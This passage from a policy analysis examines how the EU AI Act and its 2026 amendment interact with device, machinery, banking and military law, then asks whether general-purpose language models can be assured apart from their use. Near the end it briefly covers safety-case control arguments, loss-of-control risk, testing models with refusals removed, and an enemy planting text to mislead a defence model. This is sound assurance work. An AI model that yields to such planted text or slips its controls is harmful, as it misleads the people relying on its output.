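The 2026 amendment also gives makers a reason to avoid changing existing models. If a maker has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start to apply, it can keep selling units of the same type without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Suppose the maker of the eye classifier could raise its sensitivity from 98% to 99%. That would find one more case for every 10,000 people screened, but if the change counted as significant, the maker would have to make the whole product comply with the Act. Some makers will surely wait. Device law still requires them to correct dangerous faults, so the incentive mostly affects other improvements.

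Two official texts contradict each other on this point. MDCG's 2025 guide counted each unit separately, so every device sold after the deadline had to comply, whatever its type. The European Union took the opposite view in the preamble to its amendment. The guide is older and isn't binding, so makers can probably ignore that part of it.

### Bias testing with restricted data

Testing whether a model treats groups differently normally requires knowing who belongs to which group. NIST's framework calls for organisations to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. MDCG's device guidance is more specific. It asks for data that adequately represent patients' age, sex, race and ethnicity, among other characteristics, so that makers can identify subgroups for which a model underperforms.

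In US credit law, by contrast, Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race or sex outside mortgage lending, on the theory that a lender can't discriminate on the basis of something it doesn't know. That theory was better when loan officers made the decisions, because a model can treat groups differently through postcodes or shopping habits without being given anyone's race.

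Lenders can estimate race from surnames and addresses, but errors in the estimate usually hide part of the difference in refusal rates between groups. Suppose a model refuses 30% of 1,000 applicants in group A and 20% of 4,000 in group B. The estimate correctly labels 70% of group A and 95% of group B, and its errors are unrelated to who gets a loan.

| | Labelled A | Labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants actually in group A | 700 | 300 |
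| Applicants actually in group B | 200 | 3,800 |
| Refusals | 250 | 850 |
| Refusal rate | 27.8% | 20.7% |

The true gap of 10 percentage points appears to be 7, so a lender that had decided to investigate any gap of more than 8 points would miss it.

Regulation B lets a lender ask about race to test its own compliance, as long as it tells applicants that they needn't answer. The results may still be misleading if the people who answer differ from those who don't. A US lender can therefore estimate results by group, but it generally can't require the answers that would make those estimates exact. NIST's framework is voluntary, so where the two conflict, the lender should follow the law and record how uncertain its estimates are.

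European law has a more direct solution. The AI Act originally allowed providers of high-risk systems to process specially protected data, such as ethnicity or health, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. (Sex is not in this category, so ordinary data protection rules apply to it.) The amendment moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI. A lender could therefore run a bias test in Dublin that it could not run at its American branch.

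Under this permission, the provider can use protected data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and it can't let other parties access them. The ban on access protects applicants but makes independent checking harder. An outside auditor could perhaps send the provider a test program and receive only the totals, but would then have to trust that the provider ran it on the right data. Nobody can repeat the test once the provider has deleted the data.

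### Human oversight without a driver

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system and, where appropriate, intervene or stop it. The Joint Research Centre expects harmonised standards to cover ways for people to control a system and override its outputs if necessary. The UN's driving rules, by contrast, cover vehicles that nobody inside is driving.

The Act applies to vehicles only indirectly, so the two sets of rules don't yet conflict. But the European Union expects vehicle law to incorporate requirements like the Act's, including its oversight requirement, and whoever drafts them will have to decide what counts as intervention. The driverless shuttle, for example, travels at 50 km/h and can detect a pedestrian from at most 40 metres away. If a remote operator needs five seconds to notice the danger, understand it and press a button, the shuttle covers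 69 metres before it starts to brake. The operator has the power to intervene but can't do so in time to prevent the collision.

Driverless operation is incompatible with oversight if oversight means preventing each accident, but not if it means being able to bring the shuttle to a safe stop, take it out of service or keep it in the depot when snow is forecast. Article 14 allows this second reading. It accepts a stop button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state, and it ties the measures to the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. MDCG made a similar allowance for surgical robots. This resolves the conflict on paper, but the evidence of safety must then come from the software instead of the operator, because the software has to handle the 40 metres alone.

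Weapons rules differ again. The US directive requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force, which a commander might exercise before the weapon selects a target. Suppose a system defends a base against drones that fly at 50 metres per second, and detects them 500 metres away. An operator has ten seconds to decide about one drone, but only half a second each for 20 that arrive together. The army may reasonably have the commander approve the defended area and the types of target in advance. A civilian airport using the same system would probably want a person to approve each shot, since a mistake could hit a passenger plane.

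There is no contradiction here, because the AI Act exempts purely military systems. The supplier has two thresholds to meet and may need two versions of the product. Describing both as having "human oversight" isn't enough, because a buyer needs to know what the person can stop, how long they have to do it and how often they succeed in trials. The Joint Research Centre similarly wants standards to define how providers test whether oversight works, with people taking part in the tests where necessary.

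### Disclosure and secrecy

Generic frameworks encourage organisations to explain what a system can and can't do, but if the armed forces classify the test results, the supplier can't publish them. For example, a warehouse manager needs to know that fog makes a camera miss four times as many people, while an army using a similar camera would want to hide that weakness from its enemy. The requirements conflict wherever transparency means telling the public. Assessors with security clearance can review the evidence for the ministry that buys the system, but everyone else has to trust the ministry's account.

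Trade secrets are easier to deal with, because the people who need the evidence can promise to keep it confidential. A notified body can examine a model without publishing it, and a bank can agree to confidentiality in a contract. The amendment strengthens this approach when a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, by requiring the original provider to give the company enough documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and provide technical access for testing.

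But the duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A provider can avoid these disclosures with one sentence in its terms, while a company that builds a high-risk system anyway still has to prove that its product is safe. A separate duty requires suppliers of models and components in a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and access they will provide. This partly solves the problem, but only once the company has found a supplier willing to sign.

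### Several reports of one event

Suppose attackers break into a hospital's network, copy patients' eye photographs and change the classifier's settings so that it rejects photographs of patients with darker skin. Three of those patients lose their sight before anyone notices. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, this one attack could require four reports in the EU:

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Usual deadline |
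|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device law | Maker | Harm to patients | 15 days, or 10 for an unexpected serious deterioration in health |
| AI Act | Maker | Breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| Data protection law | Hospital | Loss of control over patient data | 72 hours |
| Cybersecurity law | Hospital | Attack on an essential service | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 for a fuller report |

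The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which CEN-CENELEC reproduces in its draft standard, includes death and serious harm to health as well as breaches of rights. But for medical devices, the Act limits reporting to breaches of rights, so the maker doesn't have to report an injury such as blindness twice. The remaining duplication is mostly form-filling while a hospital is also trying to restore its systems. A shared form with one deadline for the basic facts would help, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for several kinds of incident report.

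Separate reports can also mislead the authorities. They would count one event as four incidents if they added up the four databases, and if they looked at only one, they might see a data leak and miss the injuries. A common reference number for each event would fix both problems and cost very little.

Failures that go unreported are a more serious problem. The cameras on Pellworth's cold-store trucks fail to detect 2,000 people a year, and the trucks injure two of them. A regulator that received reports only of serious harm would learn of 0.1% of these failures, although the other 1,998 are just as informative about the fogged lens. Device law partly closes this gap by also requiring makers to report a significant rise in non-serious incidents. Regulators in other sectors could copy that rule, but they would have to define a near miss that a company can count, which is easier for a truck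 than for a program that summarises documents.

### Contradictions and extra cost

With unlimited money and staff, a company could resolve most of these conflicts by rating each hazard twice, building to the strictest risk test in most cases, keeping separate versions for separate customers and filing every report. Some of the extra cost, especially for repeated reports, would have no safety benefit.

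However much they spend, a US lender cannot require a car loan applicant to disclose their race, and a supplier cannot publish a classified test. These restrictions contradict requirements for exact results by group or for public evidence, and only a change in the law or the secrecy rules would remove the contradictions. Real-time human control of a driverless vehicle is also impossible at ordinary speeds, but drafters can avoid that contradiction by wording the requirement carefully. An urgent update to a medical model is an intermediate case, because the maker can always comply by withdrawing the product, but much of the burden then falls on patients.

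## Which rule applies when the EU AI Act and sector law overlap

The AI Act handles overlaps with sector law in four ways, and a company has to know which one applies to its product before it can tell what it must do. Lawyers often settle such overlaps by applying the more specific law, but EU lawmakers did not rely on that principle, probably because companies and regulators would have argued about which law was more specific for each product.

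| Solution | Main examples | Where the AI requirements are | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Systems solely for military use | In national rules, if anywhere | Mostly defence ministries |
| Relocation | Vehicles, aircraft, machinery | In the sector's own law, once the Commission adds them | The sector's usual authorities and assessors |
| Joint application | Medical devices, toys, lifts | In both laws | Usually the sector's notified body |
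| Counting existing rules | Banks | In the Act, which treats some duties as already met | The bank itself, then its financial supervisor |

The military exclusion is the simplest. The Act does not cover systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them, because the EU treaties make national security the responsibility of each member state. If a supplier sold its drone defence system to both an army and a civilian airport, the exclusion would not cover the airport's version.

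Relocation and joint application depend on Annex I, which lists EU product laws in two sections. Section B covers cars, tractors, aircraft, trains and ships' equipment, and almost none of the Act applies directly to high-risk AI in these products. The Commission is supposed to carry the Act's requirements over into the sector's rules, but how firmly it must do so depends on the wording. In aviation, the Commission only has to take the requirements "into account" when it makes certain new rules, and it has no deadline.

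Section A now contains eleven laws, including the two on medical devices. Both the product law and the Act apply to products covered by these laws, and the maker goes through one conformity assessment, as MDCG's guide describes for devices. Some product laws let a maker assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. For a product with high-risk AI, the maker can do this only if it also follows harmonised standards or common specifications (a substitute that the Commission can adopt) covering all the Act's requirements for the system. No set of standards or specifications does this yet, so a toy maker can't count on self-assessment being available when the rules start to apply in August 2028.

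Under Article 17 of the Act, a bank that builds a high-risk lending model meets most of the duty to run a quality management system by following the governance rules in financial law. It must still meet the Act's own requirements for risk management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents. These exceptions make sense because banking rules on such matters mainly protect the bank, not the loan applicant.

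In November 2025, the European Banking Authority, an EU agency that writes common rules for bank supervision, published a mapping of the Act against banking and payments law, focusing on credit scoring. It found no significant contradictions, though it expected banks to need some effort to combine the two. Laws that don't contradict each other can still cover different things. The mapping also has no legal force, so a bank's compliance with existing rules counts towards compliance with the Act only where the Act provides for it.

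### The 2026 amendment

The 2026 amendment discussed in earlier sections, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules, narrowed the definition of a safety component, moved machinery from Section A to Section B, and created a way to lift AI Act duties that sector law already covers.

The definition matters because AI inside a regulated product is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment. A component counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI that people use solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, quality control and similar functions does not count. There is an important exception, since the AI counts after all if its failure or malfunction would endanger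 health and safety. For software in a forklift truck, the definition might work like this:

| Software | Is it meant to prevent injury? | Could its failure injure someone? | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera that stops the truck for people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Program that predicts when the battery needs replacing | No | No | No |
| Program that saves power by controlling the truck's speed | No | Yes | Yes |

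The exception stops a provider from escaping the rules by describing the speed program as an energy-saving feature. But it refers to "failure or malfunctioning", and a model can cause harm while working as designed. For example, a route planner with no fault could send trucks down an aisle full of people because that is the shortest route. The car industry has separate standards for faults and for harm without a fault, but it is unclear whether the Act's single phrase covers both. The Commission should clarify this in its guidelines.

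The narrower definition makes little difference to the eye disease classifier, which is high-risk because it is itself a medical device, not because it is a safety component of something else.

### Machinery moves to Section B

Pellworth's forklift camera is a safety component of a machine, so the move to Section B will make the Machinery Regulation the source of its AI requirements. The Commission must add these requirements through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it makes under powers given to it by the Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments). The rules must reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its duties on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

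This obligation is much firmer than the one in aviation, but it still has weaknesses, including its timing. The move has already happened, but the replacement rules don't exist yet. This gap does no harm before August 2028, because the Act's requirements would not have applied to machinery until then anyway. If the Commission finished the rules six months late, makers could sell trucks for six months without meeting AI requirements equivalent to the Act's, although the rest of machinery law would still apply.

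The new rules will also be part of an annex on health and safety. The Commission must provide a level of protection "consistent" with the Act, which also protects fundamental rights, but it is not obvious how a requirement about discrimination would fit into that annex.

Finally, the list of duties to carry over covers the maker but not the user. Article 26 of the Act requires a warehouse using a high-risk system to follow the instructions, have competent people oversee it and monitor its performance. That article no longer applies to high-risk AI in machinery. Workplace safety law covers some of the same duties, but the Act would have made it more explicit that someone at the cold store has to notice that the lens is fogging.

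Until the machinery sector has its own harmonised standards for AI, Pellworth can rely on those written for the Act. Engineers' work on the generic standards will therefore still be useful in machinery, even though most of the Act no longer applies there.

### The equivalence test

The new Article 2(13) gives products in Section A a different kind of relief. It allows specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the Act to be limited, but only if sector law gives equivalent or higher protection of health, safety or fundamental rights and the limitation does not reduce the Act's overall level of protection.

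A maker can't drop a duty by applying this test itself. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that specify which systems and duties are affected, and under what conditions. Some summaries of the amendment wrongly call these implementing acts, which the Parliament can't veto. Either the Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act. They have three months to object and can extend that by another three. If the Commission adopted the acts on the last permitted day, they might not take effect until February 2028, leaving makers six months to adjust before the high-risk rules start.

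The range of the test is narrower than it first appears:

- It covers only AI in regulated products, so a bank can't use it for a lending model.
- It compares the Act with sector *law*. A standard such as ISO 14971, or a guide such as MDCG's, does not count as law, however good it is.
- It leaves out Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports, although duplicate reports are one of the more annoying overlaps.
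- It leaves out Article 26, so a hospital's duties as a user stay in place.

The European Union is not entirely consistent about why the test is needed. The preamble to the amendment describes the Act as complementing product law "without duplicating" it, but also presents the new test as a way to minimise duplication. This is probably because the two laws have different aims but require much of the same paperwork.

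### Testing one duty

Risk management is a good duty to try the test on because Article 9 of the Act closely resembles the risk management requirements in the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR). The test can be used for the eye disease classifier because the classifier is a medical device that needs a notified body, and the MDR is in Section A.

The next step is to split Article 9 into its parts, because a duty may be limited only "to the extent that" sector law is equivalent. Each part then needs a counterpart in the MDR:

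| What Article 9 requires | Closest MDR requirement | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and evaluate risks to health and safety, including from foreseeable misuse | The same, in similar words | Yes |
| Reduce risks by design first, then by protective measures, then by information and training | The same order | Yes |
| Bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level | Show that benefits outweigh the remaining risks, with clinical evidence | Yes, and probably higher |
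| Test against metrics and thresholds set in advance | Set out in advance how to judge whether benefits outweigh risks | Partly, because this concerns the device and not necessarily the model |
| Identify and reduce risks to fundamental rights | No general counterpart | No |

On this reading, the Commission could exempt medical devices from the first three parts. It might exempt them from the fourth if it also required makers to set thresholds for the model. The fifth has to keep applying to them.

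The second condition makes it hard to argue that equivalent protection of health is enough to remove the whole of Article 9, even though the "or" in the first condition's "health, safety *or* fundamental rights" could suggest it. If the classifier rejected more photographs from one ethnic group but nobody's health suffered, only Article 9 would give the maker a general duty to treat the difference as a risk, so removing it would reduce protection.

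The lawyer could make the better argument that Article 10, on data, would still require checks for bias, so *overall* protection would hardly change. But Article 10 covers the data sets used to develop and test a model, whereas the extra rejections might come from the lighting in clinics that serve one group. Still, the word "overall" seems to let the Commission trade one duty against another, and how far it can do so will probably be the most contested part of the delegated acts.

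Even if the Commission limited every equivalent part, the maker would save less than one might expect, because the test is designed to remove duties that a device maker can already meet fairly cheaply and keep the ones that cost more. The maker already does the health and safety analysis for device law, and the Act already lets it use one risk management process for both laws. The limitation would mostly spare it cross-references and some of the notified body's time. It would still have to analyse risks to rights, which is the new work.

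Some of the Act's duties could be removed completely. Article 18 requires a provider to keep its documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The MDR requires ten years from the sale of the last device, and fifteen for implants. The MDR is at least as strict for the documents that both laws cover, so a separate duty to store them is redundant.

### The dispute over medical devices

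The equivalence test will help device makers only while medical devices stay in Section A, and the Commission has proposed moving them. The move is part of COM(2025) 1023, a wider reform of the MDR and the IVDR, the regulation on laboratory tests. The German Medical Association's response explains that Article 4 of the proposal would change Annex I of the AI Act, and therefore how the Act and device law interact (Bundesärztekammer, 2026). The Commission made the proposal in December 2025, seven months before the amendment that moved machinery but left devices in Section A.

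The European Commission (2025) and industry bodies support the move to Section B. DIHK (2026), which represents German chambers of commerce, complains that the AI Act adds complexity for medical software and leads to overlapping regulation. There are good arguments for the move. Device law already requires clinical evidence, which the Act does not, and a medical regulator is better placed to decide when a surgical robot should keep running after its stop button is pressed. A single law would also spare manufacturers from having to reconcile terms such as "user" and "deployer", which refer to different parties.

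On the other side are Health Action International, a non-profit that campaigns on access to medicines and health technology, and TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations. In September 2026, TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* warned against using the device reform as cover for what it called a "Sektor-Exit" from the Act. ZWP online, a German dental news service, reported on an open letter from TÜV-Verband and three groups representing notified bodies and testing companies, which warned of a massive drop in device safety if the reform passed unchanged. The report also mentions the economic basis of the notified bodies. Members of the four industry groups earn fees from assessments, and this financial interest is a reason to check the groups' arguments but not to dismiss them.

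The rest of the reform strengthens one of those arguments. Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, lists relaxed classification rules for certain devices and an end to fixed five-year recertification among the reform's main changes. If devices moved to Section B, device law would be the main safeguard for medical AI, and the same proposal would loosen that law. Relaxed classification could matter even if devices stayed in Section A, because an AI device that no longer needed a notified body would also no longer fall under the Act's high-risk product rules.

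Delay by the Commission also has different effects in the two sections. In Section A, the Act's duties apply in full until the Commission limits them, so delay burdens makers. In Section B, delay puts patients at risk because the requirements don't apply until the Commission writes them into sector law. The standards for the Act have already missed several deadlines, so delay is a real possibility. A firm deadline like the one for machinery would reduce the risk, but wording like aviation's would not.

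Hospitals would keep their Article 26 duties under any use of the equivalence test, but would lose them in a move to Section B unless lawmakers wrote them into device law. Those duties should catch problems like the inbox that nobody reads at weekends, which the maker can do little about.

The case for moving devices now looks weak. If device law matches the Act duty by duty, the delegated acts due in August 2027 can remove most of the duplication without a move. If it doesn't, a move would lower protection until someone filled the gaps. Supporters of a move can fairly answer that makers would otherwise still have to read two laws and follow two sets of definitions. But the high-risk rules don't apply to devices until August 2028, so lawmakers have time to see what the equivalence test achieves before deciding.

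*EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*, in Pharmazeutische Zeitung, reported that the European Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the medical device reform on 3 December 2026. The same day, TÜV-Verband criticised the committee for missing a chance to improve patient safety and warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks. Its reaction suggests that some form of exemption is still under consideration. The committee's vote does not change the law, because the Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text. For now, medical devices remain in Section A, and makers should plan on meeting both laws.

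### Would a small firm save €600,000?

Supporters of the move cite an industry estimate that it would save each small firm up to €600,000. The figure is a forecast, because no device maker has yet had to comply with the high-risk rules. It is also a maximum, so it is a poor guide to what a typical firm would save.

An older estimate suggests what the industry's figure would have to include. For the Commission's original impact assessment in 2021, Renda and colleagues estimated that a company with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The higher setup cost plus four years of maintenance comes to €615,600, though the industry may have reached its figure in some other way. But a device maker would not face most of these costs, because device law already requires it to have a quality management system.

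The cost of complying with the Act is also different from the saving that a move to Section B would bring. Suppose that a small firm would in fact spend €600,000, divided as follows:

| Cost | Amount | Saving if device law takes over the Act's requirements | Saving if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate documents and procedures | €250,000 | €250,000 | €250,000 |
| Data checks, bias tests, logging and human oversight | €250,000 | €0 | €250,000 |
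| Extra time from the notified body | €100,000 | €50,000 | €100,000 |
| Total | €600,000 | €300,000 | €600,000 |

The firm saves the full amount only if nobody replaces the Act's requirements, and part of that saving comes from leaving out bias tests and other safeguards. If device law takes the requirements over, the saving is half as large, and most of it comes from removing duplication. The firm could already reduce that duplication by combining its documents and procedures, and the equivalence test should reduce it further. If protection stays the same, moving to Section B might therefore save only a small fraction of €600,000 more. The split is invented, but the same reasoning applies to any other split.

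Any estimate from before July 2026 is probably also too high, because the amendment made compliance cheaper for small firms. They can submit simplified technical documentation on a form that notified bodies must accept. Small firms without partner or linked companies can also meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way.

Better figures would help both sides. Deutsche Sozialversicherung (2026), which represents Germany's social insurers, objects that the reform as a whole lacks robust public data, for example on products withdrawn from the market and shortages in care. The cost of AI compliance would be easier to measure than either. Notified bodies could record the hours they spend on the AI part of each early assessment and publish the totals without revealing details of any product.

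## Whether a general-purpose model can be assured apart from its use

The eye disease classifier and Pellworth's forklift camera each have one purpose, but a general-purpose language model can draft both hospital letters and birthday poems. The developer knows how the training went, but only the customers know what they will use the model for, and they know very little about the training. Neither can produce all the evidence alone, so the practical question is which claims the developer can support before anyone has chosen a use.

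### Why safety may depend on the use

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without specifying a context. They give the example of phishing emails, which typically ask someone to open an attachment before a deadline, as many honest office emails do. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to. The only sure way to stop the model from writing phishing emails would be to stop it from writing emails at all. Similarly, most of what a bioterrorist would ask a model concerns ordinary biology.

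This argument is weaker than it was in 2024, because many models now work as agents that read a user's files and carry out whole tasks. An agent that writes the email and builds the fake login page has enough information to work out what they are for. But an attacker can split the job between two models so that neither has both parts. Narayanan and Kapoor apply their argument mainly to misuse and think it is weaker for accidents and bias. They accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in any context.

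Safety engineers have a different argument, which covers accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe eight steps in engineering a critical system such as an autopilot:

1. Describe the environment in which the system will operate.
2. State what the system must do there.
3. Identify the hazards.
4. Set safety requirements, including acceptable failure rates.
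5. Check that these requirements deal with all the hazards.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it and verify that it meets the requirements.
8. Combine the results in an assurance case.

The developer of a general-purpose model can't properly do steps 1 to 5, because they depend on the application. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from poor verification in step 7, but investigators have traced failures to step 5 and sometimes to earlier steps. Before the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the engineers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor. Verification is harder for a language model than for an autopilot, since nobody fully understands how a trained model works, but better verification would not replace the missing steps.

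In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) calls evaluating general models "intractable" without defined operating conditions, because they have so many applications. She recommends a separate risk assessment for each application, based on an operational design domain like that of a driverless vehicle. The domain would cover the application, the people involved, how data enter and leave, protected characteristics such as age and race, and the organisation's assets. Khlaaf lists 17 areas of application, which would make 340 combinations with five kinds of user and four kinds of interface, even before hazards are considered. Kapusta and colleagues likewise define assurance as confidence in a system "while operating within its defined scope", and a general-purpose model has no such scope until someone defines one.

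### Claims that hold in every use

Replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen O'Keefe points out in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its deployment. Evidence can be divided in the same way. A claim about a model is worth checking before its use is known if the answer will be much the same in every use.

One claim that can be assessed without a defined use is that thieves can't easily copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. No customer can do a hazard analysis for that use, because the thief deploys the model. Requiring a defined use before any assessment would therefore leave nobody responsible for this risk.

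Another claim is that the model can't give serious help to someone building a biological weapon. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls this an inability argument. The paper contrasts this with a control argument, in which safeguards prevent harm the system could otherwise cause, and a trustworthiness argument, in which people have grounds to trust the system not to cause harm. An inability argument carries over well to new deployments, because a model that can't do something can't do it in a hospital either, unless the hospital gives it new tools or further training. A control argument carries over only to customers that keep the same safeguards. As models become more capable, fewer of them can support an inability argument, so developers will have to rely more on arguments that depend on the deployment.

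Documentation of the model's training and known weaknesses is also useful to every customer. Testers can measure resistance to misuse by how much effort it takes to prompt a model past its refusals, and the result applies wherever customers leave the model and its safeguards unchanged. But it doesn't cover misuse like the phishing email, which involves no refusal to get past.

Some of this evidence can come only from the developer or from testers with special access. To find out whether a model knows how to make a weapon, testers may need a version that does not refuse requests, because otherwise they could mistake a refusal for ignorance. Only someone with access to the training data can check directly whether it contained the test questions.

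Evidence about the developer's earlier decisions is just as hard for a customer to obtain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that a safety case should cover a system's whole life, including decisions such as changing the training to limit knowledge of weapons. It criticises recent work on safety cases for advanced AI for justifying release mainly on the grounds that final tests found no problem. It points out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, not because test planes don't crash. The paper also says safety cases should be about a given use, but its criticism is a good reason to assure some things before the use is known, since a customer such as a hospital can't reconstruct a developer's decisions.

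### The EU's code of practice and developers' frameworks

European law already divides the work along these lines. The AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models their own duties, and the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show compliance. Under its transparency chapter, a developer documents its model and gives companies that build on it the information they need to understand its capabilities and limits, normally within 14 days of a request. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, whose developers have to protect the weights and assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model.

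Developers that sign this chapter must also give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, which is a company policy on managing catastrophic risks (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish theirs and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what would count as a violation.

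The code sets no limit on how often a model may leave an allergy out of a patient's notes, which is reasonable because the limit depends on the use. Developers have less excuse for the lack of clear limits in their own frameworks, which cover risks that are much the same in every use. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Several measured their risk against their competitors', which could gradually weaken standards. If each new release could be 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market, the accepted risk would rise by 61% in five releases.

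The scores date from 2025 and cover the companies' written commitments, not what they do in practice. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so developers could improve their frameworks a lot by adopting commitments their peers have already made.

### How engineers reuse components

Other industries use components whose makers don't know the final product. In the car industry, ISO 26262 calls such a component a safety element out of context. The supplier of a brake pressure sensor, for example, writes down what it assumes about the car, including the temperature range, the supply voltage and the safety level the sensor will need. It then develops and tests the sensor on that basis. The car maker has to check that its car matches the assumptions. If it doesn't, someone has to change the sensor or the car, or show that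 the difference doesn't matter.

Medical device makers sometimes have to use software without its supplier's cooperation. IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, has a category called software of unknown provenance. It covers ready-made software not developed for medical devices, and older software without adequate development records. The device maker must identify the exact version it uses. For all but the lowest-risk software, it must also state what the component has to do and what it needs to run, and review the supplier's published list of faults. The maker can use the component without the supplier's help, but the supplier's good development work counts for little in the assessment.

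Bloomfield and Rushby use aviation to illustrate why safety must be assessed in context. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software as part of a specific aircraft. An engine is also a component, but an authority can certify it separately because its maker can state the limits on temperature, speed and installation within which its performance figures hold. Certifying a language model separately depends on whether its developer can state comparable limits.

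### Assumptions and guarantees

Both the sensor and the engine rely on the same reasoning, which has three parts:

1. The supplier shows that the component guarantees G if assumptions A hold.
2. The integrator, the company that builds the component into a product, shows that A holds in its use.
3. The integrator shows that G, together with the rest of the product, makes the product safe enough.

For the sensor, A might be a temperature between −40 and 125 °C and a supply between 4.75 and 5.25 volts, and G might be an error of no more than 1%. The car maker can check A with a thermometer and a voltmeter. It still has to do the third part, because a sensor that meets G could be too slow for the brakes.

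If A doesn't hold, the component may still work, but the supplier's evidence no longer shows that it will. This puts an upper limit on how often the component can fail:

failure rate ≤ guaranteed rate + share of cases outside the assumptions

Suppose a developer guarantees that its language model gets no more than 0.1% of summaries wrong when the documents meet certain assumptions, and 2% of a customer's documents don't meet them. The model could then get up to about 2.1% of the customer's summaries wrong. If the developer cut the guaranteed error rate to 0.01%, that limit would only fall to about 2.01%. The customer would gain much more by finding the documents that don't meet the assumptions and giving them to a person.

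### Where this reasoning fails for language models

The customer needs a way to recognise those documents, but no instrument can measure whether a document is ordinary enough in the way a car maker can measure a voltage. The input to a language model can be any text, including text from someone who wants the model to fail.

Even the guaranteed error rate depends on the mix of documents. Suppose a model gets 0.1% of typed letters wrong and 3% of handwritten ones. A developer whose test set was 95% typed would report an error rate of about 0.25%. A customer with equal numbers of both would see a rate of about 1.6%, more than six times the reported rate, even though the developer had tested both kinds.

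The developer can't list all its assumptions either, because it doesn't know which features of its tests mattered. The sensor's designers know from physics that heat affects it. Khlaaf explains that a machine learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. A model might summarise consultations well only when the doctor does most of the talking, and the developer wouldn't think to list that condition until the model failed.

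Updates also make assurance harder. IEC 62304 requires a device maker to identify the exact version of the model it uses, which it can't do if the developer changes a hosted model without changing its name. Even announced updates can require a lot of retesting. Suppose a note-taking tool may omit an allergy in no more than one consultation in 1,000. By the rule used for the driverless shuttle, its maker needs about 3,000 test consultations that mention an allergy, with no omissions. If a clinician takes ten minutes to check each note, that is 500 hours of work. An update every six weeks would require more than 4,300 hours a year, the work of at least two full-time clinicians. Bisconti and Galisai propose that providers decide in advance which changes require a new evaluation, which could avoid a full retest after a trivial change. But only the developer knows what it changed, so this works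 only if the developer tells its customers.

Integrators often can't see the developer's evidence, and their own testing doesn't fully make up for this. A device maker can test image-compression software quite thoroughly without that evidence, because the software does only one thing. But a language model has so many possible inputs that the maker needs to know where the developer already found weaknesses. The developer has good reasons to keep some results secret. For example, a detailed report on weapons-related tests of the model could help an attacker. Few of those reasons apply to errors in medical summaries.

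### One language model in four products

Suppose a developer finds in testing that its model omits or invents an important fact in 0.5% of summaries. Four customers build products with the model.

The first is a supplier of clinical software, which uses the model to write notes from consultations. In a hospital with 1,000 consultations a day, a 0.5% error rate means five wrong notes a day. If doctors catch four of them, one still enters a patient's record. The developer can't know how many the doctors will catch, because that depends on how busy they are and how the screen presents the note.

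A car maker uses the same model in a voice assistant. A wrong answer about a restaurant does little harm, so the main hazard is distraction. At 100 km/h, a driver who looks at the screen for two seconds to check an answer travels 56 metres. The 0.5% figure is almost no help in assessing that risk.

At a bank, the model summarises credit files for loan officers. If it leaves out an applicant's second income, the officer may refuse a reliable borrower, and the refusal letter may give a reason based on an understated income. The bank must also check whether such mistakes are more common for some groups of applicants.

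The defence ministry runs the model on its own secure network to summarise intelligence reports. An enemy who suspects this can plant text that misleads the model, so its errors could cluster in the most important reports.

If the clinical supplier and the bank use the model on the developer's servers, the evidence divides roughly like this:

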